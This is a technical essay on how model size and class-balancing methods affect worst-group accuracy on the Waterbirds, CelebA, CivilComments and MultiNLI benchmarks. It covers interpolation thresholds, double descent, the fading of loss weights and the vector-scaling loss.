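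Earlier studies that measured both accuracies on test data disagree. The two diverged in the upweighting experiments by Sagawa and colleagues but rose together in *AGRO*. For class-balanced finetuning, the plots by LaBonte and colleagues show that WGA can fall while a model fits its training data better. With a suitable method, though, both accuracies mostly rose, so "starkly different" applies at most to models trained with unbalanced classes or the wrong method.

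LaBonte and colleagues mark the interpolation threshold on their plots at the size where at least one of the three runs *without* class-balancing reaches 100% training accuracy. On CelebA, not all three runs did. A model trained on a balanced subset has fewer examples to fit (48,534 of CelebA's 162,770 photographs), so its own threshold may lie at a smaller size than the one marked.

### How uncertain is each WGA figure?

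Test sets contain only a sample of the examples a model might meet, so a WGA measured on one has sampling error. If the true accuracy on a group is a and the test set has n examples from that group, the standard error is approximately

√(a × (1 − a) / n)

For CelebA, with a WGA of 74.1% and 180 photographs of blond men, the standard error is √(0.741 × 0.259 / 180) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. The table uses the same formula for all four datasets, on the assumption that the smallest group also has the lowest accuracy. The MultiNLI row uses a WGA of 66%, close to the 2019 result for BERT Base.

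| Dataset | WGA | Test examples in the group | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.1% | 642 | 1.5 points | 78–84% |
| CelebA | 74.1% | 180 | 3.3 points | 68–81% |
| CivilComments | 77.6% | 6,455 | 0.5 points | 77–79% |
| MultiNLI | 66% | 886 | 1.6 points | 63–69% |

The 11.9-point gain on Waterbirds is far too large to be sampling error. The standard error is 1.8 points for Atto and 1.5 points for Base. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points, a fifth of the gain. The 40-point gain on MultiNLI is even less likely to be sampling error.

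The CelebA result is much less certain. The researchers used the same 180 photographs for every model size, so the difference in accuracy between two models depends only on the photographs where one is right and the other is wrong. If two models disagreed on 30 of the 180, the standard error of the difference would be about √30 / 180, or 3 points, and a gain of about 6 points would be significant at the usual 95% level. With a separate set of 180 photographs for each model, the gain would need to be about 9 points. A steady rise over six sizes is stronger evidence than any single step, but it remains unclear exactly how large the CelebA gain is and at which model size it begins or ends.

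The study's error bars show one standard deviation over three runs, so they reflect the randomness of training, not the sampling error in the table. Averaging the runs doesn't reduce that sampling error, because all three used the same test photographs. Three runs also give only a rough idea of how much training varies. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about half to six times the observed one. This matters most for the slight decline on CivilComments past the interpolation threshold. The CivilComments test set is large enough to detect a drop of one or two points, but such a drop could still come from differences between training runs.

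Taking the lowest of several measured accuracies adds a small downward bias. If two groups had the same true accuracy and each measurement had a standard error of 1.5 points, the lower measurement would average about 0.8 points below the true accuracy. The bias is greatest when groups have similar accuracies and nearly disappears when one group's accuracy is much lower than the others'. If larger models narrow the differences between groups, measured WGA will slightly understate the improvement. The effect is far too small to change the Waterbirds result.

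### What else changes with the number of parameters?

The larger models in these experiments differ from the smaller ones in several ways, and the number of parameters is only one of them.

Width and depth mostly grow together, but a few neighbouring sizes allow a cleaner comparison. ConvNeXt-V2 Atto, Femto and Pico all have 12 blocks and differ only in width. BERT Small is wider than BERT Mini but has the same four layers, and BERT Medium has twice as many layers as BERT Small at the same width. LaBonte and colleagues do not analyse these steps separately. The largest step, from ConvNeXt-V2 Tiny to Base, is also the least controlled. The network becomes a third wider, doubles its number of blocks and triples its parameters, with no model in between to show where any change occurs.

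Pretraining is a more serious confound, as it was for Pham and colleagues. A larger model may do better only because it started with better features, and its extra capacity during finetuning may not help or may even hurt. Finetuning two networks of the same size, one with good pretraining and one with poor, would help separate the effect of pretraining from that of size, but the main experiments do not include such a pair.

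Using the same training settings for every size could also affect the trend. A learning rate of 0.00001 is standard for finetuning a model like BERT Base, but small networks often need a larger one. BERT Tiny may have been undertrained after 20 passes, and LaBonte and colleagues report final training losses only for the Base models, so the reported losses can't rule this out. If it was undertrained, the 40-point gain would partly reflect how poorly the settings suited the smallest models. Tuning the learning rate separately for each size would test this.

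Five or six sizes in each family can show a direction but are too few to support a reliable formula. LaBonte and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, an equation that predicts accuracy from size. Between the smallest and largest models on Waterbirds, WGA rises by an average of about 2.5 points per doubling of parameters, but nothing in the data suggests that the rate is constant, and it cannot continue indefinitely because accuracy stops at 100%. Extrapolating is also risky because WGA on CivilComments had already begun to decline before the models reached 110 million parameters.

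## Why does the method of balancing the classes change the size trend?

On CivilComments, larger BERT models had lower worst-group accuracy (WGA) under upsampling and upweighting but mostly higher WGA under mixture balancing, although all three methods give the two classes equal weight. The methods differ in how many distinct examples they leave in the training set and how much weight each example carries. These differences probably matter more for models large enough to fit every example, which would explain why the choice of method can reverse the trend.

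### What each method does to the training data

Subsetting happens once, before training, so the model never sees the discarded examples. On Waterbirds, subsetting keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and 1,113 of the 3,682 landbirds. Both groups of landbirds shrink in proportion, so landbirds on water fall from 184 to about 56, give or take roughly six depending on the draw. On CelebA, subsetting discards 114,236 photographs of non-blond people but keeps all 1,387 of blond men, because they belong to the smaller class.

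Upsampling keeps every example but changes how often each one comes up. For each place in a batch, the training program picks one of the classes with equal probability, then picks a random example from that class. If an epoch on CelebA consists of 162,770 draws, as many as there are training photographs, about half of the draws go to the 24,267 blond photographs. Each blond photograph then comes up about 3.4 times per epoch, or 67 times in 20 epochs, while each non-blond photograph comes up about 12 times in 20 epochs. A photograph of a blond woman comes up as often, on average, as one of a blond man, because the draws don't depend on gender.

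Upweighting samples the data as usual but multiplies the loss on each example of the smaller class by the class ratio, which is 5.71 for CelebA. On average this has the same effect as upsampling, but individual batches look different. A batch of 32 photographs includes at least one blond man about 60% of the time under upsampling, but only about 24% of the time under upweighting, where each such photograph counts 5.71 times as much.

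Mixture balancing, which LaBonte and colleagues proposed in 2024, combines subsetting with upsampling. If r is the class ratio after discarding, then in one epoch (as many draws as there are retained examples):

each example of the smaller class comes up (1 + r) / 2 times

each example of the larger class comes up (1 + r) / (2r) times

The method is the same as subsetting when r = 1, because every example appears once, and the same as upsampling when r equals the original ratio, because nothing is discarded. The table compares the methods on CelebA over 20 epochs, with a 3:1 mixture as an example.

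| Method | Non-blond photographs kept | Times each blond photograph comes up | Times each remaining non-blond photograph comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 138,503 | 20 | 20 |
| Subsetting | 24,267 | 20 | 20 |
| Mixture, 3:1 | 72,801 | 40 | 13 |
| Upsampling | 138,503 | 67 | 12 |
| Upweighting | 138,503 | 20, with 5.71 times the loss | 20 |

On Waterbirds, the methods leave these numbers of distinct photographs:

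| Method | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling or upweighting | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Mixture, 2:1 | 2,115 | 111 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Subsetting | 1,057 | 56 | 56 | 1,057 |

Landbirds on water have 2.5% of the total weight in every row. Subsetting therefore gives them the same weight as the other methods do, but it leaves fewer different photographs to learn from.

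### WGA fell during training

LaBonte and colleagues compared the methods throughout training at a single model size, using ConvNeXt-V2 Base for images and BERT Base for text. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed under upsampling and upweighting, and ended no higher than without class-balancing. They report no collapse on Waterbirds, where the classes are more balanced.

Subsetting was the best method on CelebA but lowered WGA on Waterbirds. Mixture balancing was the best method on the other two datasets and made the collapse on CelebA much milder. When the researchers repeated the image experiments with Swin Transformer and ResNet, subsetting again did poorly on Waterbirds, and upsampling and upweighting again collapsed on CelebA.

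Some of the same researchers had seen a decline before. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, noticed that WGA on CivilComments fell as training went on, but they did not explain it. They had balanced the classes by upsampling, and the 2024 paper blames that choice. Their WGA at the end of training, with a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, was:

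| Dataset | No balancing | Class upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | 44.1% | 66.3% |
| CivilComments | 63.8% | 60.2% |

In 2023, upsampling raised WGA on CelebA by 22 points. By 2024 that gain had disappeared, which LaBonte and colleagues attributed to training about three times longer. Both studies trained for 20 epochs on CelebA, so each photograph came up equally often, but the 2024 runs made three times as many updates because they used batches of 32 photographs instead of 100. They also used a different optimiser, so the extra updates may not be the only reason for the change.

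### Is overfitting to repeated examples the cause?

The cause of the measured fall in WGA is still a conjecture. LaBonte and colleagues write that they "believe" the models overfit to the minority group within the smaller class, such as blond men, because upsampling draws those examples far more often and upweighting gives them far more weight. This explanation is plausible, but several results suggest it is incomplete.

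Upweighting doesn't repeat examples more often than ordinary training, but WGA collapsed under it too. Repetition is therefore not necessary for collapse, and the explanation has to rest on the extra weight. The number of repeats also doesn't predict where collapse occurs. Over 100 epochs on Waterbirds, upsampling shows each waterbird about 215 times, more than three times as often as it shows each blond man in CelebA, yet WGA didn't collapse and ended at 79.9%. The imbalance between the classes may matter more, since the two datasets with a collapse also have the most unequal classes. This is only a hint, because there are just three datasets and they differ in many other ways.

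Idrissi and colleagues' best class-upsampling runs on CelebA stopped after about 19 epochs on average. By then, the model had seen each blond photograph about 63 times, nearly as often as in the 2024 experiment, but worst-group accuracy was 82.9%. Idrissi and colleagues had tuned the learning rate, the batch size and the penalty on large parameters, so a similar amount of repetition need not be harmful under other settings.

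Each blond woman in the training data is repeated as often as each blond man, so repetition can't by itself explain why a model would do badly on the men. The men must also be rare enough for the model to memorise them as exceptions. Giving extra weight to only the blond women in one run and only the blond men in another would help show which group's extra weight causes the poor performance.

LaBonte and colleagues also tested whether mixture balancing needs to discard data. They kept the whole dataset and drew, say, two examples of the larger class for each one of the smaller class. This did worse than mixture balancing and collapsed in much the same way as upsampling, which they attribute to the classes still being unequal. But at 2:1 on CelebA, each blond photograph would come up about 45 times in 20 epochs instead of 67, so the collapse should have been milder if repetition were the whole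 problem. Discarding part of the larger class seems to have an effect beyond changing how often each class is drawn.

Part of the advantage of subsetting on CelebA could come from shorter training. If an epoch is one pass through the retained photographs, 20 epochs take about 30,000 updates with subsetting and 102,000 with upsampling. Comparing the methods after the same number of updates would show whether it does.

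The best support for the overfitting explanation comes from the 2023 paper. LaBonte and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, on data that they had held out from the earlier training. Class upsampling and class subsetting then gave nearly the same WGA:

| Dataset | Upsampling, last layer only | Subsetting, last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.6% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 73.7% | 74.6% |
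| CivilComments | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| MultiNLI | 64.7% | 64.5% |

A last layer has only a few thousand parameters and can memorise much less than a whole network, so it makes sense that repeating examples did little harm. The Waterbirds row is less informative than the others because each kind of bird in the held-out data appears equally often on land and on water. There was therefore no rare group of landbirds for subsetting to shrink.

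### Why the method could matter more for larger models

With unlimited data, the choice of method should not matter. LaBonte and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Stromberg and colleagues that subsetting groups and upsampling them have the same best solution when there are infinitely many training examples. Upweighting has the same objective as upsampling on average, so it would share that solution.

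Real datasets are finite, and a large model can fit all of the examples. In CelebA's training data, only 2.0% of the men are blond. Every class-balancing method raises the blond share of the men's total weight to 10.6%, but upsampling and upweighting leave 48 different photographs of non-blond men for each photograph of a blond man, while subsetting leaves about eight.

A small model can't fit every photograph, so the weights affect which errors it makes. In a model that fits them all, the weights may lose much of their influence, as Rosset and colleagues proved for logistic regression. Which distinct photographs the training set contains would then matter more than their weights. If so, upsampling and upweighting should help less as models grow, while discarding data should keep helping. This fits the size trends on CivilComments.

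The same reasoning explains why subsetting has mixed effects on Waterbirds. Among photographs with a land background, it raises the share of waterbirds from 1.6% to 5.0%, which should help waterbirds on land. Among those with a water background, it lowers the share of landbirds from 14.8% to 5.0%, which should hurt landbirds on water. It also discards more than half of the dataset, so the loss of landbirds on water may not be the only reason WGA fell.

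Discarding data has some theoretical support. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. It proves that cutting all groups to the same size can lower worst-group error when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme examples are fairly common. The proof concerns groups, so it does not establish that cutting *classes* to the same size will help.

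Training time may instead explain the size trends. Larger models usually fit their training data in fewer epochs. If WGA peaks early and then falls, a large model will be further past its peak after 20 epochs than a small one, and WGA will appear to fall with size. LaBonte and colleagues describe how WGA changed during training only for the Base models, so we cannot use their results to separate this effect from that of size itself. Comparing models of different sizes at the same training loss would help.

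### Conflicting advice about discarding data

Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsetting, because on average it did worse than no balancing. But their scores for each dataset give a less uniform picture:

| Dataset | No balancing | Class upsampling | Class subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 68.0% | 64.9% |
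| CivilComments | 61.3% | 67.5% | 51.2% |

Subsetting did no harm on CelebA. Its poor average comes mostly from CivilComments, the only dataset on which Idrissi and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the methods that train without group labels.

The MultiNLI row suggests how noisy these comparisons are. MultiNLI's classes are already almost equal in size, so class subsetting discards only 309 of the 206,175 training examples. Losing 0.15% of the data is very unlikely to lower WGA by 2.7 points, so the drop more likely comes from chance in the tuning and training. The 3.1-point loss on Waterbirds is not much bigger, so it could also be due to chance.

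Idrissi and colleagues suggest that subsetting fails because it can discard most or all of a rare group. This could happen on Waterbirds, but not to blond men in CelebA or to toxic comments that mention no identity, because those groups belong to the smaller class, and subsetting keeps all of that class. Discarding rare groups might explain the CivilComments result if their test scores use the finer identity groups, some of which are small. They mention the four-group version only in connection with training group DRO.

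The two teams therefore agree that subsetting is a poor choice on Waterbirds. On CelebA they disagree mostly about upsampling, which did well when Idrissi and colleagues tuned it with group labels and collapsed when LaBonte and colleagues trained with it for a long time under standard settings. For someone who can't tune with group labels, subsetting looks safer when the larger class contains no small group, but checking this requires at least a rough idea of the groups.

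### Can early stopping prevent the collapse?

Early stopping means keeping the model from the epoch with the best validation performance. Idrissi and colleagues had already found that WGA under class upsampling tended to peak early and then decline on the four real datasets. The 2024 paper is therefore not quite right to say that researchers had previously noticed the collapse only in synthetic data. Its contribution was to show that, with standard settings, the decline can remove the whole benefit of balancing.

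LaBonte and colleagues collected published results for class upsampling with early stopping in their 2023 paper. They can be set beside the best results without early stopping from 2024:

| Dataset | Upsampling with early stopping | Best method without early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.5% | 81.1% |
| CelebA | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 78.9% | 77.6% |

The two columns come from different networks and training settings, and the early-stopped CelebA result has a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so the small differences mean little. Still, early stopping appears to prevent most of the collapse on CelebA and CivilComments without discarding any data. LaBonte and colleagues agree that well-tuned early stopping seems to help, but they left it out to measure the full effect of overfitting.

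Early stopping may work partly because it resembles subsetting. Upsampling draws examples at random with replacement, so a short run never reaches many examples of the larger class. If that class has N examples, Idrissi and colleagues calculate that k draws from it will reach, on average,

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ)

different ones. On CelebA, one epoch of class upsampling reaches about 44% of the non-blond photographs. After three epochs the figure is 83%, and after six it is 97%, so the resemblance does not last long. (They give 44% for a run of three epochs, but their formula gives that figure after about one.)

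Their results also suggest that long training can lower WGA even without upsampling. When they considered only runs with weak regularisation and no early stopping, average WGA across the four datasets fell by 6.5 points for class upsampling, 8.5 for class subsetting and 9.4 for no balancing, but only 1.5 for group subsetting. WGA fell no less with class subsetting than with class upsampling, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that upsampling and upweighting are the main causes of collapse.

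Early stopping would also change what a size trend measures, because each model size would need its own stopping point. The trend would then compare models at their best epochs instead of after full training. LaBonte and colleagues did not make that comparison, so WGA under upsampling might rise with model size if each model were stopped early.

### Choosing a method without group labels

Choosing the epoch or balancing method with the best WGA requires a validation set with group labels. Average accuracy is a poor substitute because it favours models that do well on the larger class. When Idrissi and colleagues chose their settings by average accuracy, average WGA fell by 24.4 points for class subsetting, more than for any other method they tried.

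LaBonte and colleagues selected the same balancing methods with worst-class accuracy as with WGA, but worst-class accuracy can change very little when accuracy on a rare group changes a lot. Only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in the CelebA validation set are men. If accuracy on blond men fell by 30 points and accuracy on blond women stayed the same, accuracy on the blond class would fall by only 1.8 points.

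The success on Waterbirds is weaker evidence than it seems because building its validation set required knowing the backgrounds. In that set, half of the birds of each kind are on land and half are on water, so the rare groups make up half of each class, and failures on them greatly affect worst-class accuracy. A practitioner who set aside some of the training data instead would have far fewer examples from the rare groups.

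LaBonte and colleagues also tried a score, proposed by Tsirigotis and colleagues in 2023, that uses a biased model in place of group labels. For the biased model, they used one that they had finetuned without class-balancing. They sorted the validation examples by true class and by the biased model's prediction, which gives four sets when there are two classes, and averaged the new model's accuracies on those sets. If the biased model relies on the background, the waterbirds that it mistakes for landbirds will mostly be on land, so that set roughly matches the rare group. Selecting by this score gave the same method as selecting by WGA on CelebA and CivilComments. On Waterbirds it gave upsampling, whose WGA was 1.2 points lower than that of the method selected by WGA.

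In these tests, both scores were used to choose among only a few balancing methods and mixture ratios. Early stopping requires choosing among many epochs, and often among many training settings as well, so success in these tests does not show that either score could be used to decide when to stop.

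## What changes once a model is large enough to fit every training example?

Once a model fits every training example, its training accuracy can't rise, but its accuracy on new examples can still change. Class weights in the loss also tend to lose their influence if training continues long enough. This may be why upsampling and upweighting helped the large models so little on CelebA and CivilComments.

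### The threshold depends on more than the number of parameters

Counting parameters gives a rough prediction of the interpolation threshold. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) expected a network with several classes to reach it at about one parameter per training example per class. Their small networks, trained on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes, reached the threshold at about 40,000 parameters. By the same rule, BERT would need about 620,000 parameters to fit the 206,175 training pairs in MultiNLI. BERT Base has 109 million, but LaBonte and colleagues report that it never reached 100% training accuracy.

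The rule ignores how long and by what method the model trains. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, instead defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples, n, that it can fit almost perfectly:

effective complexity = the largest n for which the expected training error is at most ε

The threshold is where the effective complexity equals the size of the training set. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so it can take a model past the threshold without adding any parameters. More training examples, wrong labels and random changes to the training images raise the model size needed to reach the threshold. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* describes a similar shift in image generators as the amount of data changes. Regularisation can keep a model from reaching the threshold.

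LaBonte and colleagues flipped and cropped their training photographs at random, which probably raised the threshold. They also used weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every update, but it must have had almost no effect. AdamW multiplies the decay setting (0.0001) by the learning rate (at most 0.00001), so each update shrank a parameter by at most one part in a billion. Over the roughly 100,000 updates on CelebA, the shrinkage totals at most 0.01%.

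Discarding data to balance the classes lowers the model size needed to fit every training example, so the thresholds marked on the plots by LaBonte and colleagues may not apply to their balanced models. They also define the threshold in two ways. In their main figure on model size, they mark it where the "model reaches 100% training accuracy", but in the matching figure for average accuracy, they mark it where at least one run of the *unbalanced* model does.

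Requiring exactly 100% training accuracy is also strict. BERT Base finished training on MultiNLI with a loss of about 0.01. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so the model can have misclassified at most about 1.4% of the training pairs. Nakkiran and colleagues set ε, the training error they tolerate, at 10%, and by that standard BERT Base was past the threshold. The remaining errors could still matter a great deal for worst-group accuracy (WGA), because 1.4% of the training set is about 3,000 pairs and the rarest group has only 1,521.

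### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that as a model gets more complex, its test error first falls and then rises because it starts to fit chance patterns in its training data. Belkin and colleagues found that error can fall a second time once a model passes the interpolation threshold, the size at which it can just fit every training example. They called this pattern double descent. In one experiment, they trained random-feature models on 10,000 handwritten digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With many more features, the error fell below that of every model smaller than the threshold.

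Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the training data, so a few wrong labels can distort the whole fit. A larger model has many ways to fit the same data, and training can reach a better one. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this by fitting curves to ten points. With 4,000 features instead of 40, the curve was smoother, and the scaled size of its parameters fell from about 695 to 159.

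The peak in test error does not always appear. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the width of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With correct labels, test error only levelled off near the threshold, but it peaked when they deliberately mislabelled some of the images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, test error peaked even with the original labels.

Newer work has linked the peak to using a single fitted model. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) compared ordinary training with an approximate average over many plausible models, and the average showed no pronounced peak. When the images had random labels, the ordinary model's loss at the peak was about four times that of the approximate average. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) adds evidence that larger networks do not necessarily learn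 more complex functions for unseen examples. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no full theory for deep networks.

Double descent explains little of the steady rise in average accuracy that LaBonte and colleagues report, because they measured accuracy on training examples. Even a steady rise in test accuracy would not require double descent, because the larger models also started with better pretrained features. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size.

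Double descent shows that fitting every training example is no reason to expect a larger model to do worse on average, but it doesn't show the same for rare groups. In the 2020 upweighting experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, average error kept falling as models grew past the size needed to fit every training example, while worst-group error stayed high.

### Worst-group accuracy on either side of the threshold

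LaBonte and colleagues say it is unclear why worst-group accuracy kept improving past the threshold on Waterbirds and CelebA but fell slightly on CivilComments, and they leave the question to future work.

LaBonte and colleagues mention one possible explanation, taken from a simplified linear model in Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 paper. In that model, the effect of size depends partly on how much information the spurious feature carries compared with the core feature, but LaBonte and colleagues did not measure this ratio in their datasets. The effect also depends on the share of examples in majority groups. In the linear model, a larger share makes increasing model size more harmful to worst-group accuracy, but these datasets seem to show the opposite. The share is 95% on Waterbirds, where large models improved, and 62% on CivilComments, where they got slightly worse.

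Another possibility is that the largest BERT models were only just past their threshold on CivilComments, though nobody seems to have tested this. Nakkiran and colleagues found that extra complexity can hurt performance near this threshold, especially when some labels are wrong, and toxicity labels are probably less reliable than hair colour labels. ConvNeXt-V2 had fewer than 5,000 photographs to fit on Waterbirds, so it may have been much further past its threshold. If this explanation is right, WGA on CivilComments should recover in models larger than BERT Base.

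LaBonte and colleagues also conclude that modern language datasets are complex enough that standard models do not interpolate them, "greatly improving robustness at scale". This conclusion is too strong, because BERT did interpolate CivilComments, which is also a language dataset. The larger gain on MultiNLI, which BERT never fitted completely, could have come from the difficulty of the task or the poor performance of the smallest models rather than from the failure to fit every example.

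Earlier results suggest that fitting MultiNLI almost completely does little harm to WGA. BERT Base had a WGA of 65.7% in the 2019 experiment, where it fitted nearly every example, and a only slightly higher 67.6% when Idrissi and colleagues chose its stopping point by WGA. A cleaner test would train one BERT model until it fits every example and measure WGA along the way.

### Why loss weights can stop mattering

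Example weights lose their influence most clearly in logistic regression on linearly separable data, where some linear boundary puts every training example on the correct side. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent without regularisation then approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The position of that boundary depends only on where the examples lie, so weighting or duplicating them doesn't change the classifier that training approaches.

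To see why, write m for an example's margin score, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly and grows with the model's confidence. With a weight of ω, the loss on that example is ω × ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). When m is large, this is almost the same as

ω × e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln ω)

A weight of 5.71, the class ratio in CelebA, therefore has the same effect as lowering the score by ln 5.71, or 1.74. Once the model has separated the data, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up its parameters. The scores then grow without limit, so a fixed shift of 1.74 matters less and less.

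Take a toy dataset with one non-blond example at x = −1 and one blond example at x = +1. The classifier computes wx + b and predicts "blond" when the result is positive, so its boundary is at −b/w. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between the examples, at 0. Give the blond example a weight of 5.71 and use the simpler loss e⁻ᵐ, so that the total loss is

5.71 × e^−(w + b) + e^−(w − b)

If w and b start at zero and gradient descent takes very small steps, then after training time t (the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates):

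w + b = ln(1 + 11.42t)

w − b = ln(1 + 2t)

| Training time t | w | b | Boundary with weighting | Boundary without weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.71 | −0.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 6.17 | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10.77 | 0.87 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.38 | 0.87 | −0.06 | 0 |

Early in training, the weight moves the boundary well towards the non-blond example, so the model classifies more inputs as blond. Later, b stops growing while w keeps growing, so the boundary moves back to the middle.

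Unlike weighting, subsetting can remove the examples nearest the boundary, which moves the maximum-margin classifier. Subsetting might therefore keep its effect in large models when weighting does not. Whether the new boundary is better for the rare groups depends on the features that the classifier uses.

### How far does this apply to real networks?

The drift back is very slow. In the toy example, training a hundred times longer, from t = 10,000 to t = 1,000,000, moves the boundary only from −0.08 to −0.06. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) shows that, more generally, the distance from the maximum-margin solution shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. A real training run always stops before the loss weights have lost all their effect, and stopping early preserves more of that effect.

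The proof also covers only linear models, not ordinary deep networks, so Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested the idea by experiment in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to the share of test images classified as dogs.

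On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The figures are not quite comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each weight, which removes some of the random variation. Still, the weights seem to have had little effect by the end of training.

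They found the same fading when they finetuned BERT Base to recognise sentences with the same meaning, but the predictions of the most heavily weighted models took more than 100 epochs to settle, and people usually finetune BERT for only three or four. In all their experiments, the predictions began to converge only long after training accuracy had reached 100%. The effect of the weights can therefore fade once a model crosses the interpolation threshold, but it doesn't disappear immediately.

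Some training choices slowed or prevented the fading of the weights' effect. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect, as the theory suggests, because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, also preserved some of the effect in a ResNet, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. Subsampling a class, by contrast, clearly changed the network's predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change.

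Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), when training runs for a finite number of steps, the weights can still affect how well the model generalises by changing the margin.

These findings suggest another explanation for the collapse of WGA under upsampling and upweighting. LaBonte and colleagues attribute it to overfitting to repeated or heavily weighted examples, but the benefit of the class weights may instead have faded during training. WGA would then fall back towards its level without balancing, which is roughly where it ended on CelebA and CivilComments. The benefit would shrink more in large models, which usually fit the data sooner. The weight decay in these runs was much too weak to preserve it.

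The explanation is incomplete. LaBonte and colleagues also saw the collapse in ResNets on CelebA, where batch normalisation might have preserved some of the weights' effect. Fading also can't explain why WGA in their 2023 experiment on CivilComments was 3.6 points lower with upsampling than without balancing. Training otherwise identical models with and without class weights and checking whether their predictions converge would help distinguish fading from overfitting.

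### Changing the margins instead of the weights

If weights fade because they only shift an example's score, multiplying the score should have a more lasting effect. This is the idea behind the vector-scaling (VS) loss, which Kini and colleagues proposed in 2021. For an example in group g with score m, the loss is

ω × ln(1 + e^(−Δm + ι))

Each group has its own values of ω, Δ and ι. The weight ω and the added term ι both amount to a fixed shift, so they lose their influence as m grows, while the factor Δ becomes more important. On separable data, gradient descent approaches a classifier that gives every example a score of at least 1/Δ, so halving Δ for a group doubles the minimum score for its examples.

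In the toy example, suppose Δ is 1/2 for the blond example and 1 for the other. The scores must satisfy w + b ≥ 2 and w − b ≥ 1, and the smallest parameters that satisfy both are w = 1.5 and b = 0.5. The boundary settles at −1/3, twice as far from the blond example as from the non-blond one, and further training doesn't move it back.

Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analysed how this affects worst-group error in a linear classifier trained on artificial data with a core feature and a spurious one. They set Δ roughly in proportion to each group's share of the training data. They proved that as the number of input dimensions grows, worst-group error can approach zero even when the groups are extremely unequal in size, as long as the core feature is at least as strong as the spurious one. If the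 loss uses only weights and added terms, the error can stay above a fixed level however large the model gets.

So larger models don't necessarily do badly on rare groups, at least in this setting. But the proof requires the number of dimensions to exceed roughly the square of the number of training examples. Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs, and the last layer of a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 inputs. The proof also requires the parameters to start at or very near zero, whereas finetuning starts from pretrained values.

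The method also needs a group label for every training example, so it is not a direct replacement for class-balancing. Someone with only class labels could set Δ by class, but blond men and blond women would then have the same required score. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) corrects the model's score for each example without labels of the spurious feature. It reports an average improvement of 5.5 percentage points over earlier methods on several benchmarks. Neither LaBonte and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues used a loss of this kind in their comparisons of model size, so it is uncertain whether one would make WGA rise more reliably with size in finetuned networks.

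## Why might a larger model memorise minority examples instead of learning from them?

A model that fits its whole training set can classify the rare groups correctly there either by relying on core features, which also work on new examples, or by relying on the spurious feature and memorising the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argued that training leads large models to whichever solution requires less memorisation. If the exceptions are few and the core features are noisy, that solution uses the spurious feature, and the model fails on new examples from the rare groups. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so if they carry enough weight in the loss, it has to rely on the core features.

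A simulation and a proof for a simplified linear model support this account. It is less clear whether the account applies to pretrained models with balanced classes, and other theorists have described settings in which extra size helps the minority.

### A simulation with equal classes and unequal groups

The simulated training set has 3,000 points. Each has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1. The model sees 100 noisy core numbers whose mean is y, and 100 noisy spurious numbers whose mean is a. Two quantities describe the data:

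majority fraction = points with a = y / all points

spurious-core information ratio = variance of the core noise / variance of the spurious noise

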